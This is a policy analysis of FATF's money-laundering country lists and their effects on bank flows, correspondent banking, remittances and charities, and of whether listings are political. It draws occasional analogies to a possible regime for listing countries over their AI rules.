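The model controlled for inflation, debt, money supply and several other variables, and country-quarter observations missing any of those figures were dropped. That cut the listed countries from 47 to 10 and the observations from 3,288 to 656. On those 656, the two critics found almost the same fall in bank liabilities with or without the controls. They concluded that the controls made little difference and left them out, which let them include all 47 listed countries and 88 that had never been listed. The fall shrank to between 2 and 3% and was no longer statistically significant. When they kept the controls and estimated the missing figures,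 the effect was slightly positive but also not significant.

The critics also used a newer method that compares each group of listed countries with countries that were never on the list. The usual calculation can compare a country listed in 2014 with one listed in 2010, which is already affected by its own listing. They applied the newer method to listings from 2010 to 2020 and found no significant effect on cross-border bank liabilities, portfolio investment, direct investment or World Bank aid.

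To find out why, they interviewed people who work on customer checks, many of them at companies that sell banks information about clients. Three points came up repeatedly.

- FATF's lists compete with many others, from governments, the EU, the United Nations and Transparency International, and these often conflict. A compliance officer whom other researchers had interviewed described 35 pages of list names, with twelve lists to a page.
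- Large banks know far more about individual customers than a country's name can tell them. One had 43 million gigabytes of customer data.
- The companies that score customers give FATF's lists no special weight. The Wolfsberg questionnaire mentions FATF in nine questions and never asks about its lists.

Yet governments act as though the lists were ruinous. One official compared the prospect of being listed to "a gun to the head". The critics explain this as a "rational myth", a term from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt procedures because they look rational, and that hardly anyone checks whether they work. FATF's technical handbook and formal reviews make it seem certain that markets will punish listed countries, governments pass laws to avoid this, and the new laws persuade everyone else that the threat was real. The critics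 see a parallel in OPEC, the group of oil-exporting states, whose members and customers behave as if it could set the world oil price.

This is a serious challenge to Morse, whose estimate rested on ten listed countries. It is much weaker evidence that listing has no financial effect. The newer calculation's central estimate is a fall of about 9% in quarterly bank liabilities, but the range runs from a 35% fall to a 26% rise, wide enough to include effects as large as those in the SWIFT data. The method also counts a country as listed in every quarter after its first listing, even once it has left the list. The critics say only that a widespread effect is hard to justify from the data, and they are cautious about reading their results as causal.

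The interviews also have limits. A company that sells detailed customer data has an interest in describing a country list as crude. The absence of a question about the listing from the questionnaire proves little, because the New York correspondent has no need to ask the bank in Port Moresby whether Papua New Guinea is on a public list. Even if a country's listing is not the main thing a bank looks at, it could be enough to make the bank close an account that was barely worth keeping.

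### Why the results differ

| Study | Sample | Measure | Effect of listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morse | 10 listed countries, 2010–2015 | Cross-border bank liabilities | About 15% lower |
| Collin and colleagues | 225 countries and territories, 2004–2014 | Number of SWIFT payment messages | 7–10% fewer received, no consistent change in those sent |
| Kida and Paetzold | 81 countries, 28 of them listed, 2000–2017 | Capital inflows | Lower by 7.6% of GDP |
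| The critics' rerun of Morse | 135 countries, 47 of them listed, 2010–2015 | Cross-border bank liabilities | None that is significant |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | 86 countries, 45 of them listed, 2000–2024 | Bank payments, capital flows, foreign exchange | Bank and capital inflows lower by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

Some of the findings seem to conflict only because the researchers measured different things. The number of payments can fall by 8% while their total value hardly changes. Bank liabilities are a stock built up over years, so a bad six months may barely change them. Older studies often used annual data, which can hide a short dip.

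FATF lists countries because their institutions are weak, and weak institutions put off investors anyway. A simple comparison with unlisted countries would therefore attribute the effect of weak institutions to the listing. Comparing each country with its own past accounts for weaknesses that stay constant, but not for those that appear at the same time as the listing, such as a banking scandal or a change of government. These new weaknesses tend to make the measured effect too large.

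FATF publishes a country's evaluation long before it decides on a listing, so a bank that has read the report may leave before the listing. Comparing the months before and after the listing would then miss much of the damage. Researchers disagree on whether this happens. Collin and colleagues found no significant drop in payments before a listing and a somewhat delayed response after it, whereas Lagarda and Verastegui found signs that capital moved early.

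Studies also differ in what they count as "the list." Between 2000 and 2006 FATF published a list of "non-cooperative" countries, which was closer to a black list. Kida and Paetzold count its members as grey-listed, as do Lagarda and Verastegui. Collin and colleagues combined all of FATF's categories in their main estimate and then separated them. The critics left out countries listed before 2010 when they used the newer technique, and combined the grey list with most of the black one.

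Finally, the result depends heavily on the controls. When they controlled only for each country's normal level and the date, Lagarda and Verastegui found no significant effect on bank inflows either. A significant effect appeared once they added variables such as US interest rates and credit ratings. They think these variables removed interference that had hidden the effect. A sceptic could answer that controlling for each date should already account for anything as global as a US interest rate, and that adding variables also changes which countries stay in the sample.

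Overall, the evidence favours a modest loss of incoming money, probably larger in poorer countries, over either extreme. The SWIFT counts and the 2026 estimates use different data but agree on the direction of the effect, and the critics' range is too wide to rule them out. The 7.6% figure is best treated as an upper bound.

### Whether laws change

The evidence that listing changes laws is simpler and in some ways stronger. Morse found that listed countries became more likely to make terrorist financing a crime in the way FATF requires. The critics did not re-examine that finding, and they assume in their own argument that governments respond to the lists.

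The timing of some laws is also hard to explain without the threat of listing. Collin and colleagues mention that Afghanistan passed legislation a day before a FATF meeting to avoid a worse category, and that the Philippines did much the same less than a month before another meeting. Monaco passed most of its new laws before it was listed, as many countries do when they fear a listing. This makes the full effect of listing difficult to measure, because a country that reforms in time never appears in the data as listed. Other pressures can also contribute. Nauru complied after its listing in 2000, but it also faced a US embargo.

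If a government will change its laws because it believes a listing will hurt it, an AI listing might produce new laws before any cloud provider had closed an account. But governments had reason to believe that financial listings would hurt them, because they had watched American regulators fine banks billions of dollars and cut others off from the dollar. No cloud provider or app store has a comparable record of punishing countries for their AI rules.

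New laws may also have less effect than intended. Lagarda and Verastegui's record of listings since 2000 shows that about 30 countries were put on a list more than once. Papua New Guinea was listed from February 2014 to June 2016 and again in February 2026. Countries return partly because FATF raised its demands. Kida and Paetzold note that it began to assess results as well as laws in 2012–13, so countries that had left the list because of legal reforms could return for failing to apply them.

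### Whether laundering falls

The evidence is thinnest on this point, which none of the studies above measures. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their data do not separate legitimate money from dirty money. A fall in inflows could mean that launderers have gone elsewhere, that migrants' families are receiving less, or that people have moved to channels the data miss, such as money-transfer shops and stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency). Kida and Paetzold checked a line in national accounts that picks up unrecorded flows. It rose slightly at the time of a listing, but too little to account for the fall in official inflows.

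The best evidence is about FATF's evaluations, which also cover countries that are never listed. *No Country for Dirty Money?*, by Lee, Fracassi and Roukny, estimates the effect of an evaluation using the fact that FATF evaluates countries at different times. Detected cases of money laundering rose by 37%, but there was no measurable effect on fraud or on trafficking in drugs and people. The rise may reflect better policing of the same amount of laundering, because if the crimes that produce the money continue, somebody is presumably still laundering the proceeds.

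Trade between countries fell by 4%, mainly in goods that are easy to use for money laundering, while foreign direct investment rose by 8%. Some of the lost trade may therefore have been criminal trade that the rules were meant to stop. The rise in investment suggests that stricter controls can attract money even if a listing drives it away.

A national rule can push dirty money out of banks. In *Drug Money and Bank Lending*, Williams, Slutzky and Villamizar-Villegas found that after Colombia introduced a regulation against drug money, deposits fell in municipalities with heavy drug trafficking. Banks that had relied on those deposits then cut their lending to firms elsewhere in the country.

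## Limiting the harm when banks cut off whole countries

The Colombian firms that lost credit elsewhere in the country had no part in the drug trade, and most customers who lose an account because their country looks risky have done nothing wrong either. Banks know this but close the accounts anyway, because an honest client can cost a bank more than it brings in.

### The bank's arithmetic

A bank that looks only at money keeps a client if

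fee income > cost of checks + (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty).

A hypothetical respondent bank pays its correspondent $60,000 a year, and checking it costs the correspondent $40,000. The correspondent estimates a 1 in 2,000 chance each year that this client will lead to a $100 million penalty, which adds an expected cost of $50,000. The account has an expected loss of $30,000 a year, so the correspondent closes it.

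The correspondent can't be sure a client is honest, so it prices the client like others of the same type. With 2,000 such accounts, it would earn $120 million, spend $80 million on checks and expect one penalty of $100 million. Closing them all would save it $60 million but cut off 1,999 clients who would never have caused trouble. More careful checking doesn't necessarily change the decision. If spending another $20,000 a year on checks for each account halved the chance of a penalty, it would still lose an average of $25,000 per account.

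This sum leaves out the losses of the client and of the importers and families who use its accounts. A remedy therefore has to change one of the terms or take the decision away from the bank. One example is a safe harbour, a promise that a bank which follows set steps will not face a penalty. The changes below are also invented.

| Change | Income | Checks | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
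| None | $60,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | −$30,000 |
| Guidance or shared files make checks cheaper | $60,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 | −$15,000 |
| A safe harbour cuts the chance of a penalty to 1 in 20,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | $5,000 | +$15,000 |
| A cap limits the penalty to $30 million | $60,000 | $40,000 | $15,000 | +$5,000 |
| A government pays $35,000 a year towards the account | $95,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | +$5,000 |
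| The law obliges the bank to keep the client | $60,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | −$30,000 |

The cost of checks would have to fall by three quarters for that alone to save this account. Protecting banks from penalties works better in theory, but a regulator that removes their fear of penalties to protect honest clients also reduces the pressure on listed governments.

A cloud provider that faced large fines for serving the wrong AI developer would weigh each customer's fees against the cost of checking it and the risk of a fine, as banks do. A small developer in a listed country pays little, and checking it may cost almost as much as checking a large one.

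### How many correspondents have gone

The usual measure is the number of active correspondents, which counts the banks that exchanged SWIFT payment messages for each pair of countries, so a bank active in ten country pairs counts ten times. That number kept falling after 2018. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's article *Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific* (2023), it had fallen about 30% between 2011 and 2022, although the number of payments had risen by 61% and their value by 37%.

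The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI, 2023), a group of central banks, broke the figures down by region.

| Region | Change in active correspondents, 2011–22 | Dollar payments only |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | −47% | −50% |
| Oceania | −38% | −55% |
| Africa | −34% | −41% |
| Eastern Europe | −34% | −46% |
| Rest of Europe | −34% | −41% |
| Asia | −30% | −39% |
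| Northern America | −19% | −19% |

A large fall in the number of correspondents is not always harmful. Western Europe still had about 22,000 after losing 31%, while Micronesia had 23 after losing 44%. Melanesia, which includes Papua New Guinea, lost 63% of its correspondents overall and 76% of those for dollar payments. The average Melanesian country had direct links with 59 other countries in 2011 and 29 in 2022. West Africa lost only 23% of its correspondents, although it is far poorer than Western Europe and FATF has listed several of its countries.

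CPMI had promised an annual review until 2023, but its public series ends with the 2022 data. An adviser writing for Trade Treasury Payments in 2026 said that the decline slowed in 2024 and 2025 but gave no figures. The adviser was more concerned that many emerging-market banks now rely on one large correspondent for dollars, because that correspondent can ask for more documents or informally limit their payments without closing an account. Several of the remedies discussed below date from 2023 or later, so the series does not cover them.

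### Why banks leave

Rules against money laundering only partly explain why banks end correspondent relationships. Rice and von Peter cite a 2017 survey in which about 40% of banks gave a change of business strategy as a reason. About a third had closed accounts that were no longer profitable, because of the required checks or for other economic reasons, and 22% cited compliance and reputation. FATF's *High-Level Synopsis of the Stocktake of the Unintended Consequences* (2021) likewise concluded that profit concerns were the main driver and that rules against money laundering were a related factor.

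These categories overlap. The correspondent in the example could truthfully tell a survey that the account was unprofitable, but its entire $90,000 cost came from checks and the fear of a penalty. FATF has an obvious interest in blaming low profits, though it acknowledges that compliance costs can reduce them directly.

Mergers explain little of the loss of correspondent banks. Most of the large ones happened before 2012. Banking became more concentrated in 70 of the countries that Rice and von Peter studied, but this explained only 5% of the differences in losses between countries, and nothing measurable once they included other factors.

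They also found that countries FATF repeatedly designated as high-risk lost about 20 percentage points more of their correspondents, whereas a shorter time on the monitoring list had a weak effect, if any. Growing economies lost fewer correspondents and corrupt ones lost more. The analysis is preliminary and can't fully separate the effect of a listing from that of the weak controls that led to it. Still, banks were not leaving at random, and the governments behind the rules wanted part of the retreat. The harm to limit is the harm to clients who would have passed a proper check.

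### Lost accounts and lost exports

In *Broken Relationships*, Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023) measured how ordinary firms are affected when local banks lose correspondents. They surveyed banks in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Türkiye about the correspondents they had lost, then used branch locations to match the banks with the accounts of nearby exporters from 2011 to 2020. A firm counted as affected once any bank with a branch in its locality had lost a correspondent. They compared it with similar firms in places where no bank had yet lost one.

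Affected firms were more likely to stop exporting, and their export sales fell. Higher sales at home made up only part of the loss, so total revenue fell, and employment later fell too. The effect persisted, which suggests that firms could not simply move to another bank. Besides passing on payments, correspondents back letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay the exporter once documents prove that the goods have shipped. A new trading partner may insist on one.

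The study found no systematic difference in export trends between affected and unaffected localities before the withdrawals, which suggests that correspondents were not simply leaving places already in decline. It also controlled for the capital and lending of local banks. Linking larger firms to their own main banks gave similar results.

A broader comparison of 17 countries in emerging Europe used the BNP Paribas penalty of June 2014 as a turning point. Exports and imports grew more slowly afterwards in countries that lost more correspondents. BNP Paribas had set aside $1.1 billion but paid nearly $9 billion, so other banks had to reconsider how large a penalty to expect. In the example above, a correspondent that expected a penalty of $12 million would have kept the client and earned $14,000 a year.

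*Broken Relationships*, the team's later version (Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, forthcoming in the *Review of Financial Studies*), adds that small and medium-sized firms were hit especially hard and that some firms closed. The four countries have many banks, so a firm on a Pacific island may have fewer ways to adapt. However, Rice and von Peter cite a World Bank survey of eight emerging economies that found little effect on the economy as a whole, because local banks coped with fewer and costlier correspondents. Both findings can be true, since small exporters can lose their foreign customers without much change in national totals.

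### Somali remittances

Somalis abroad send home money equal to between a quarter and a third of Somalia's GDP, depending on the estimate. Few Somali banks had links abroad in the 2010s, so families relied on money-transfer companies, which needed bank accounts in Britain and the United States.

In May 2013 Barclays told about 250 money-transfer companies that it would close their accounts. They included Dahabshiil, the largest one serving Somalia. Barclays argued that some firms lacked the checks to spot crime, which is a reason to examine each firm individually. In November the High Court in London ordered Barclays to keep Dahabshiil's account open until a trial could decide whether closing it would break competition law. The two sides settled in April 2014, and Barclays ended the relationship after a transition period.

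The American case came in February 2015, when Merchants Bank of California announced that it would close the accounts of all its Somali-American money-transfer companies, according to TXF's *Why are banks withdrawing from correspondent banking*. A federal regulator had ordered the bank to tighten its controls the year before. The regulator had reason for concern, as FinCEN fined Merchants $7 million in 2017 for serious failures in monitoring money-transfer companies, some of them owned by bank insiders. Although these failures were the bank's, every Somali company it served lost its account.

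Money still reached Somalia, but some companies carried it as cash on flights, which is harder for the police to trace than a bank transfer. The pressure on Somali banks also continued. In an article from *The Banker*, reproduced by Gonzalo Raffo InfoNews (2023), the head of the Somali Bankers Association complained that foreign banks' reluctance was holding back remittances and business. SWIFT data in the article showed that the country's correspondent relationships fell 10% in 2022.

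The wider effect on prices is less clear. Sending $200 abroad still cost an average of $13, or 6.5%, in early 2025, according to World Bank figures cited by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Rice and von Peter found that costs had fallen in most countries, though generally by less where more correspondents had left.

### Pacific and Caribbean states

Papua New Guinea lost 56% of its correspondents between 2011 and 2022, while the number of payments more than doubled. Fiji lost 66%, but *Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific* reports little pressure there, partly because most of its banks are large and foreign-owned and can use their parents' accounts. Tonga lost only 49%, yet two of its small banks had recently lost their dollar accounts. The harm therefore depends as much on who owns the local banks as on how many correspondents have left.

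CPMI's figures show a similar spread in the Caribbean. Antigua lost 61% of its correspondents, but its payments rose by 36%. Belize lost 54%, and the number and value of its payments both fell by more than a quarter.

No South Pacific country in the Australian study had lost all access to correspondent banking. Their banks paid more for their remaining accounts and sometimes had to accept limits on the customers or payments they could handle. Transfer companies also reportedly took cash to the islands. The outlook has not improved much since. The World Bank's *Safeguarding Financial Lifelines in the Pacific* (2025) described some countries as close to financial isolation, and Komai (2026) reported that in May 2026 the Asian Development Bank's director general for the Pacific still called the withdrawal of correspondent banks a growing structural challenge.

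### Charities and governments that misuse the standards

Relief charities send money to the places banks consider riskiest. In July 2014, a year and a half after its $1.9 billion penalty, HSBC told several British Muslim organisations, including the relief charity Ummah Welfare Trust, that it would close their accounts. In some cases the only reason it gave was that they fell outside its "risk appetite". Charities that keep their accounts may still face slower and more expensive transfers.

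FATF's 2021 synopsis names de-risking as one of four kinds of unintended harm, along with financial exclusion, undue targeting of non-profit organisations, and damage to human rights, especially the right to a fair procedure. On financial exclusion, FATF admitted a fault in its own standards. They require stricter checks where risk is high, but only permit simpler checks where risk is low, and attach warnings to the simpler ones. A cautious regulator or bank therefore has little reason to use them.

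On non-profits, FATF found that some countries had justified restrictive laws "in the name of 'FATF compliance'", in some cases deliberately. They had supervised organisations intrusively, restricted their funding and bank accounts, or dissolved them. The synopsis names no country, but there are well-known cases:

- In July 2020 Serbia's anti-money-laundering office asked banks for the records of dozens of journalists and civil-society groups.
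- In December 2020, weeks before an election, Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority had banks freeze the accounts of two large groups, the Uganda National NGO Forum and the Uganda Women's Network. It alleged terrorist financing, and the accounts reopened in February.
- In the same month Türkiye passed a law against financing weapons of mass destruction that also let the interior minister suspend staff of associations who faced terrorism charges.

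Uganda was on the grey list at the time, and Türkiye was trying to stay off it. A government under pressure can give itself a power it already wanted and present it to foreign assessors as reform. An AI listing could invite the same abuse. A government told to improve its oversight of chatbots might order companies to hand over their users' conversations.

FATF's evaluators were poorly placed to stop this. According to the synopsis, their reports had largely left out abuses of rights linked to the standards, even when reliable sources had reported them widely. *Good Intentions*, from RUSI, a London defence and security think tank, predicted in 2021 that FATF's study would point to reforms that FATF would be unwilling to make. FATF has since done more than that prediction suggested. Its *Mitigating Unintended Consequences* describes a 2023 revision of Recommendation 8, on non-profits, which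 tells governments to limit their measures to the organisations at risk. Evaluators now meet civil-society groups, and FATF is working on a procedure for handling abuse of its standards. These changes help a charity that its own government is harassing, but they don't help much when a foreign bank quietly closes its account.

### Making checks cheaper

In 2015 central bankers asked FATF to clarify how much a correspondent bank must know about its customers' customers (Philstar, *BIS reviews correspondent banking activities*, 2015). If a New York correspondent had to investigate every importer with an account at a bank in Port Moresby, its fees could not cover the work. FATF answered in October 2016 that its standards did not require this, and US regulators had said much the same about American law that August.

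The guidance settled the legal point, but it did not visibly stop banks from withdrawing. CPMI's figures show that Africa's active correspondents fell by 5.8% in 2016 and 5.4% in 2017. In Latin America and the Caribbean they fell by 5.5% in 2016 and by between 5.3% and 8.6% a year from 2017 to 2022. The decline might have been worse without the guidance, but the effect was probably small, because a correspondent must still ask questions when a payment looks odd and remains liable if the respondent turns out to be bad. European rules are also adding work. The Payments Association's *Beyond de-risking* notes that a new EU regulation sets explicit enhanced checks for correspondent accounts, particularly for respondents in higher-risk countries.

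Banks can also save money by keeping each customer's documents in a shared file. The African Export-Import Bank launched such a system for Africa, called Mansa, in 2018. South Pacific central banks began studying a regional electronic system in 2020, but in June 2022 they decided to give priority to national ones. Even with a shared file, each bank remains responsible for its own decision about the customer.

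In February 2025 FATF addressed the imbalance its synopsis had found by revising Recommendation 1, on assessing risk. Measures should now be "proportionate" to the risk, and countries should allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is low. Supervisors should also look out for banks that do more than the rules require. The revision could help poor customers who want a basic account and have few documents. It offers less to respondent banks, because Recommendation 13 still requires extra checks on every foreign respondent. It is too early to judge the results, since countries must first change their own rules and FATF's evaluators must check whether banks respond.

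An AI scheme could easily avoid the original mistake by making the lighter check for low-risk developers as compulsory as the heavier one for high-risk developers.

### Safe harbours and rights to an account

Safe harbours change the term that matters most in the example, but governments have granted only narrow ones. An American law of January 2021 protects a bank that keeps an account open at the written request of police or prosecutors, usually so they can watch a suspect. In December 2022 the UN Security Council exempted humanitarian aid from its asset freezes, which gives banks some protection when they handle payments for relief charities. Neither measure covers an ordinary respondent bank in a grey-listed country.

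Regulators have a reason not to offer banks a safe harbour. If a fixed list of steps protected banks from penalties, they would complete the steps and stop looking for crime, and criminals would learn the list. One authority also can't always make promises for another. BNP Paribas had to settle with federal and state prosecutors, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and New York's financial regulator, and a bank would put less trust in a safe harbour that bound only one of them.

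A legal right to an account takes the decision away from the bank. Since 2016, EU countries have had to ensure that consumers living legally in the Union can get a basic payment account. Since 2018, EU law has also required banks to give payment companies, including money-transfer firms, access to accounts on objective and proportionate terms, and to explain any refusal to the regulator. The European Banking Authority nevertheless found in 2022 that de-risking was still happening across the EU. A bank that must keep an unprofitable client can charge it more, delay its payments or leave that line of business. No country gives foreign banks a general right to hold accounts at its own banks.

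The Dahabshiil case suggests a more modest protection than a duty to serve. The court order did not save the company's account, but it gave the company time to find other banks. Requiring a bank to give notice and a written reason would burden it much less, and would let an honest client correct a mistake. A rule requiring cloud providers and app stores to give both before dropping a developer, except in urgent danger, would be just as light a burden.

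### Public back-up channels

Governments can also pay to keep a channel open. The Pacific has gone furthest, with a $68 million project financed by the World Bank and run by the Pacific Islands Forum, the region's intergovernmental body. The project covers Fiji, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Samoa, Tonga, Tuvalu and Vanuatu, and Solomon Islands has since joined as the eighth member (World Bank, *Solomon Islands Joins Regional Initiative to Safeguard Financial Lifelines*, 2025).

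The Pacific Islands Forum's *CBR Project 2025 Annual Report* (2026) explains how the back-up should work. The project hires a bank to act as a temporary correspondent. A local bank can apply after a triggering event, such as losing its correspondent in a major currency, and must meet agreed anti-money-laundering standards. The hired bank checks whether the applicant is eligible, monitors it and helps it improve its controls so that it can win back an ordinary correspondent. The checks stay in place, but their cost shifts to the public.

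The project has been slow to start. The World Bank approved it in August 2024, and it took effect in April 2025. Four financial institutions put themselves forward and three were shortlisted. The Forum planned to sign a contract by June 2026, and until then a local bank that lost its dollar account could not use the scheme.

Australia supported a bank that already operated in the Pacific. The OECD's *Safeguarding financial access in the Pacific by engaging Australian banks* describes a ten-year government guarantee of up to A$2 billion for ANZ, one of Australia's largest banks, from October 2025. ANZ pays an annual fee for it, is investing another A$50 million in its Pacific business, and will keep its transfers into the region fee-free for as long as the guarantee lasts. The Australian Treasury thinks it will probably never have to pay out. Nauru was about to lose its only bank when a treaty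 with Australia brought in the Commonwealth Bank, which opened there in 2025.

These results are easier to observe than those of any guidance, because a branch either stays open or closes. They also depend on a rich neighbour with a motive to help, which Belize and Somalia lack. Australia's government worries that other powers will fill the gap if its banks leave. The NZ Herald reports that ANZ had earlier sold assets in Papua New Guinea, that Westpac, another Australian bank, had tried to sell its Pacific business, and that Bank of China has opened an office in Papua New Guinea.

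## Judging whether a list is political

Australia supports banks in the Pacific partly because it fears that rival powers would replace them. Listed governments often suspect that similar rivalries decide who goes on FATF's lists, although FATF calls listing a technical, peer-led process. Here, a listing is political if something other than the country's laws and practice decided it, such as an alliance, a feud or the size of the country's economy. Outsiders can rarely observe motives, but they can apply three tests.

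1. Does the body treat like cases alike? Countries with similar failings should get similar results, whoever their friends are.
2. Who votes? A country has more reason to accept a decision if countries like it took part and its rivals could not settle the matter.
3. Can a country foresee what will get it off? The body should set out its demands at the start and not add to them as the country meets them.

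### Pakistan

Nearly every country on FATF's grey list got there through a bad evaluation. FATF added Pakistan in June 2018 because the United States, with European support, nominated it over the financing of terrorist groups. As of early 2023, Pakistan was the only country FATF had listed through a nomination. It avoided the black list by agreeing to an action plan. *Pakistan and the Financial Action Task Force* (2018), from the Singapore research institute ISAS, lists 26 points in the plan, while later reports list 27.

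By June 2021 Pakistan had met 26 of the 27 conditions. FATF kept it on the list and gave it a second plan with six more points, according to The Express Tribune's *India admits it 'ensured' Pakistan remains on grey list* (2021). On 18 July India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told an online training session for leaders of his party, "Due to us, Pakistan is under the lens of FATF". Pakistani politicians demanded an explanation from FATF, Dawn reported in *'Disgraceful': Politicians question FATF after India 'admits interference'*. Pakistan's government replied, in its Press Information Department's *Indian External Affairs Minister's Confession of Politicizing FATF Against Pakistan* (2021), that the remark vindicated its long-standing complaint about India. It also questioned India's fitness to co-chair the Joint Group that was assessing Pakistan, The Express Tribune reported.

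Indian commentators answered that one state can't dictate to FATF's 39 members, and a writer in Indian Defence Review added that Pakistan had offered no evidence of how India had done it. The record partly supports them. At a 2020 review, Türkiye was reportedly the only member that backed Pakistan's removal, according to RUSI's *Financial Crime Country Lists in a Fragmenting World Order*, so India was far from alone. RUSI also suspected that Türkiye had its own reason, since it seemed likely to be listed next. The one condition Pakistan hadn't met in 2021, prosecuting leaders of terrorist groups, was a serious one. The six new points followed from a 2019 regional evaluation that gave Pakistan the lowest grade on ten of 11 outcomes. With those scores, Pakistan would have gone to review without any nomination.

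FATF's decision rule means that a few hostile members can't put a country on the list, but they may be able to keep it there. Under FATF's procedures, updated in October 2024, the status quo stands if the Joint Group, the review group and the plenary all fail to reach consensus, so a listed country stays listed. *The participation of low and middle-income countries*, published by U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, describes each member as having a de facto veto, though in practice it has taken three or four objections to stop a proposal. The procedures call for Joint Group participants to act as independent experts and disclose conflicts of interest. They bar a country under review from supplying a co-chair, but contain no similar bar for its rivals.

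Pakistan completed both plans and left the list in October 2022, after more than four years. Its complaint is strongest on foreseeability, because it had one step left in its first plan when it was given six more. It is still unproven whether India caused that. Jaishankar may have been describing real influence or boasting to an audience from his party, and FATF keeps its deliberations confidential.

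### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates was on FATF's list from March 2022 to February 2024, less than half as long as Pakistan. South Africa, Nigeria, Türkiye and Vietnam were among the countries still listed after the February 2024 plenary, according to KnowYourCountry's *Outcomes FATF Plenary, 23 February 2024* (2024).

The Emirati government said it had finished its plan, and pointed to new courts for financial crime and a steep rise in fines and confiscations. Critics, including Transparency International, thought the removal came too soon. Russian money had poured into Dubai after the invasion of Ukraine, and investigators kept finding suspect gold and property there. In April 2024 the European Parliament blocked the Commission's attempt to take the country off the EU's own list, partly over evasion of sanctions on Russia. The Commission removed it only in 2025, in the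 same regulation that added Monaco.

The two sides were partly measuring different things. FATF's standards on sanctions cover only those of the UN Security Council, which has imposed none on Russia over Ukraine. A country can therefore help Russians evade European sanctions without failing the sanctions part of its FATF plan. The Emirates' listing does well on foreseeability, since the country had one plan and left the list when FATF judged the plan complete. Equal treatment is harder to judge, because a rich state can hire investigators and set up courts much faster than Nigeria can, which would shorten its time on the list even if every member voted on the merits.

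### Russia

FATF suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, saying that Russia's actions ran counter to its core principles. The suspension was still in force in June 2026, according to FATF (2026). Russia is still bound by the standards and still belongs to the Eurasian regional body. It has never been on the black list that FATF publishes today.

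Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist Russia, citing the financing of the war and Russia's dealings with Iran and North Korea. Moscow calls even the suspension of its FATF membership politically motivated. Russia's scores in its last evaluation, which FATF adopted in October 2019, were not nearly poor enough to trigger a review, so they could not have been the basis for a listing. A nomination could have been, since FATF's criteria allow one when a country appears to pose a substantial risk of financing weapons proliferation. Press reports say that China, India and other members opposed a listing.

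FATF's suspension of Russia was political because it responded to a war and not to an evaluation. Its refusal to list Russia is more ambiguous. A defender can say that FATF kept a dispute about membership separate from a technical judgement, and a critic can say that Russia had powerful friends and Myanmar did not. Suspension took away Russia's say, but its friends could still block consensus. The EU doesn't need their agreement, and in December 2025 the Commission announced that it would add Russia to the EU's own list. An AI body that worked by consensus and included both the United States and China could hardly list either of them.

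### The European Commission's 2019 list

The Commission usually follows FATF, but on 13 February 2019 it used its own method to name 23 high-risk jurisdictions. FATF had listed 12 of them. The other 11 included Saudi Arabia and four US territories: American Samoa, Guam, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands.

The same day, the US Treasury objected that the territories had had no meaningful chance to respond, and told American banks to disregard the list. Saudi Arabia lobbied European governments. On 7 March all 28 member states rejected the list, arguing that the process was not transparent and did not respect the listed countries' right to be heard. The Commission defended its method, and the European Parliament supported the Commission.

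The member states had a fair point about procedure. A country can't fix its failings in time to avoid being listed if it learns of them shortly before publication. But what happened next suggests that procedure was not their only concern. In May 2020 the Commission adopted a new method, with more time for dialogue, and proposed 12 additions, all of them countries that FATF had already listed. Saudi Arabia and the US territories were not among them. Judged by equal treatment, the rejected list may have been fairer, since it put Saudi Arabia and the US territories through the same assessment as Samoa and Ghana. It failed because the governments with the final vote had more to lose from a dispute with the United States and Saudi Arabia than from one with Samoa.

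### Weak spots in rich members

These disputes concern which countries get listed, but bias can also enter earlier, through the rules that determine which countries' failings FATF examines closely enough for a listing to be possible. A body could judge every country under review fairly and still publish a lopsided list if its rules sent few rich countries to review.

FATF listed 65 jurisdictions between 2010 and 2020. None belonged to the G7, and only Argentina and Türkiye belonged to the G20. U4 notes that critics in Morocco, which FATF listed in February 2021, asked why Luxembourg was not on the list.

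The thresholds for review explain much of this. They depend on how many things a country does badly, not on how much money passes through it. In 2016 the United States received the lowest effectiveness grade for failing to find out who really owns American companies, but that was one outcome out of 11, far too few to trigger a review. A small country with middling courts, supervisors and police can meet the threshold while a financial centre with one enormous gap does not. FATF puts members with such gaps into "enhanced follow-up", where experts check their progress. It can escalate to a ministerial visit, a critical public statement and even suspension, but this process is much less visible than the grey list.

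During a review of its procedures that began in 2019, FATF considered letting a single low grade trigger a review, at first only for its own members. Britain and several regional bodies supported the change, but other members blocked it, for what one participant thought were self-interested reasons. The members that opposed it also rejected a plan to add company ownership to the core Recommendations that can trigger a review. The only stricter rule that passed lowered the number of poor technical ratings that leads to a review from 20 to 15 for the new round of evaluations.

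Wealth is not complete protection, however. FATF listed Iceland, a founding-era member, from 2019 to 2020, and later Croatia and Bulgaria, both EU states.

### Who takes part

FATF's standards reach almost every country, but only its members take part in its consensus decisions. None of them is low-income under the World Bank's classification. India is the poorest member, and South Africa is the only African one. Other countries take part through nine regional bodies, which attend plenaries and working groups as associate members but have no share in the final decision.

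Poorer countries have more influence over the technical work. Experts from any member of FATF or a regional body can join a Joint Group once they have completed the training. One of the group's two co-chairs represents the regional bodies, and a review of a regional member should ideally include a lead reviewer from a regional body. These groups matter because the plenary can change their agreed proposals only by consensus. The discussions are closed, so it is hard to tell whether poorer countries use this influence.

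Countries can now attend FATF meetings as guests in their own right, as Jamaica and Nigeria did in June 2026. A Global Strategy Group, in which the chairs of the regional bodies advise FATF's president, met for the first time that month. Both steps let poorer countries express their views but do not change the consensus rule.

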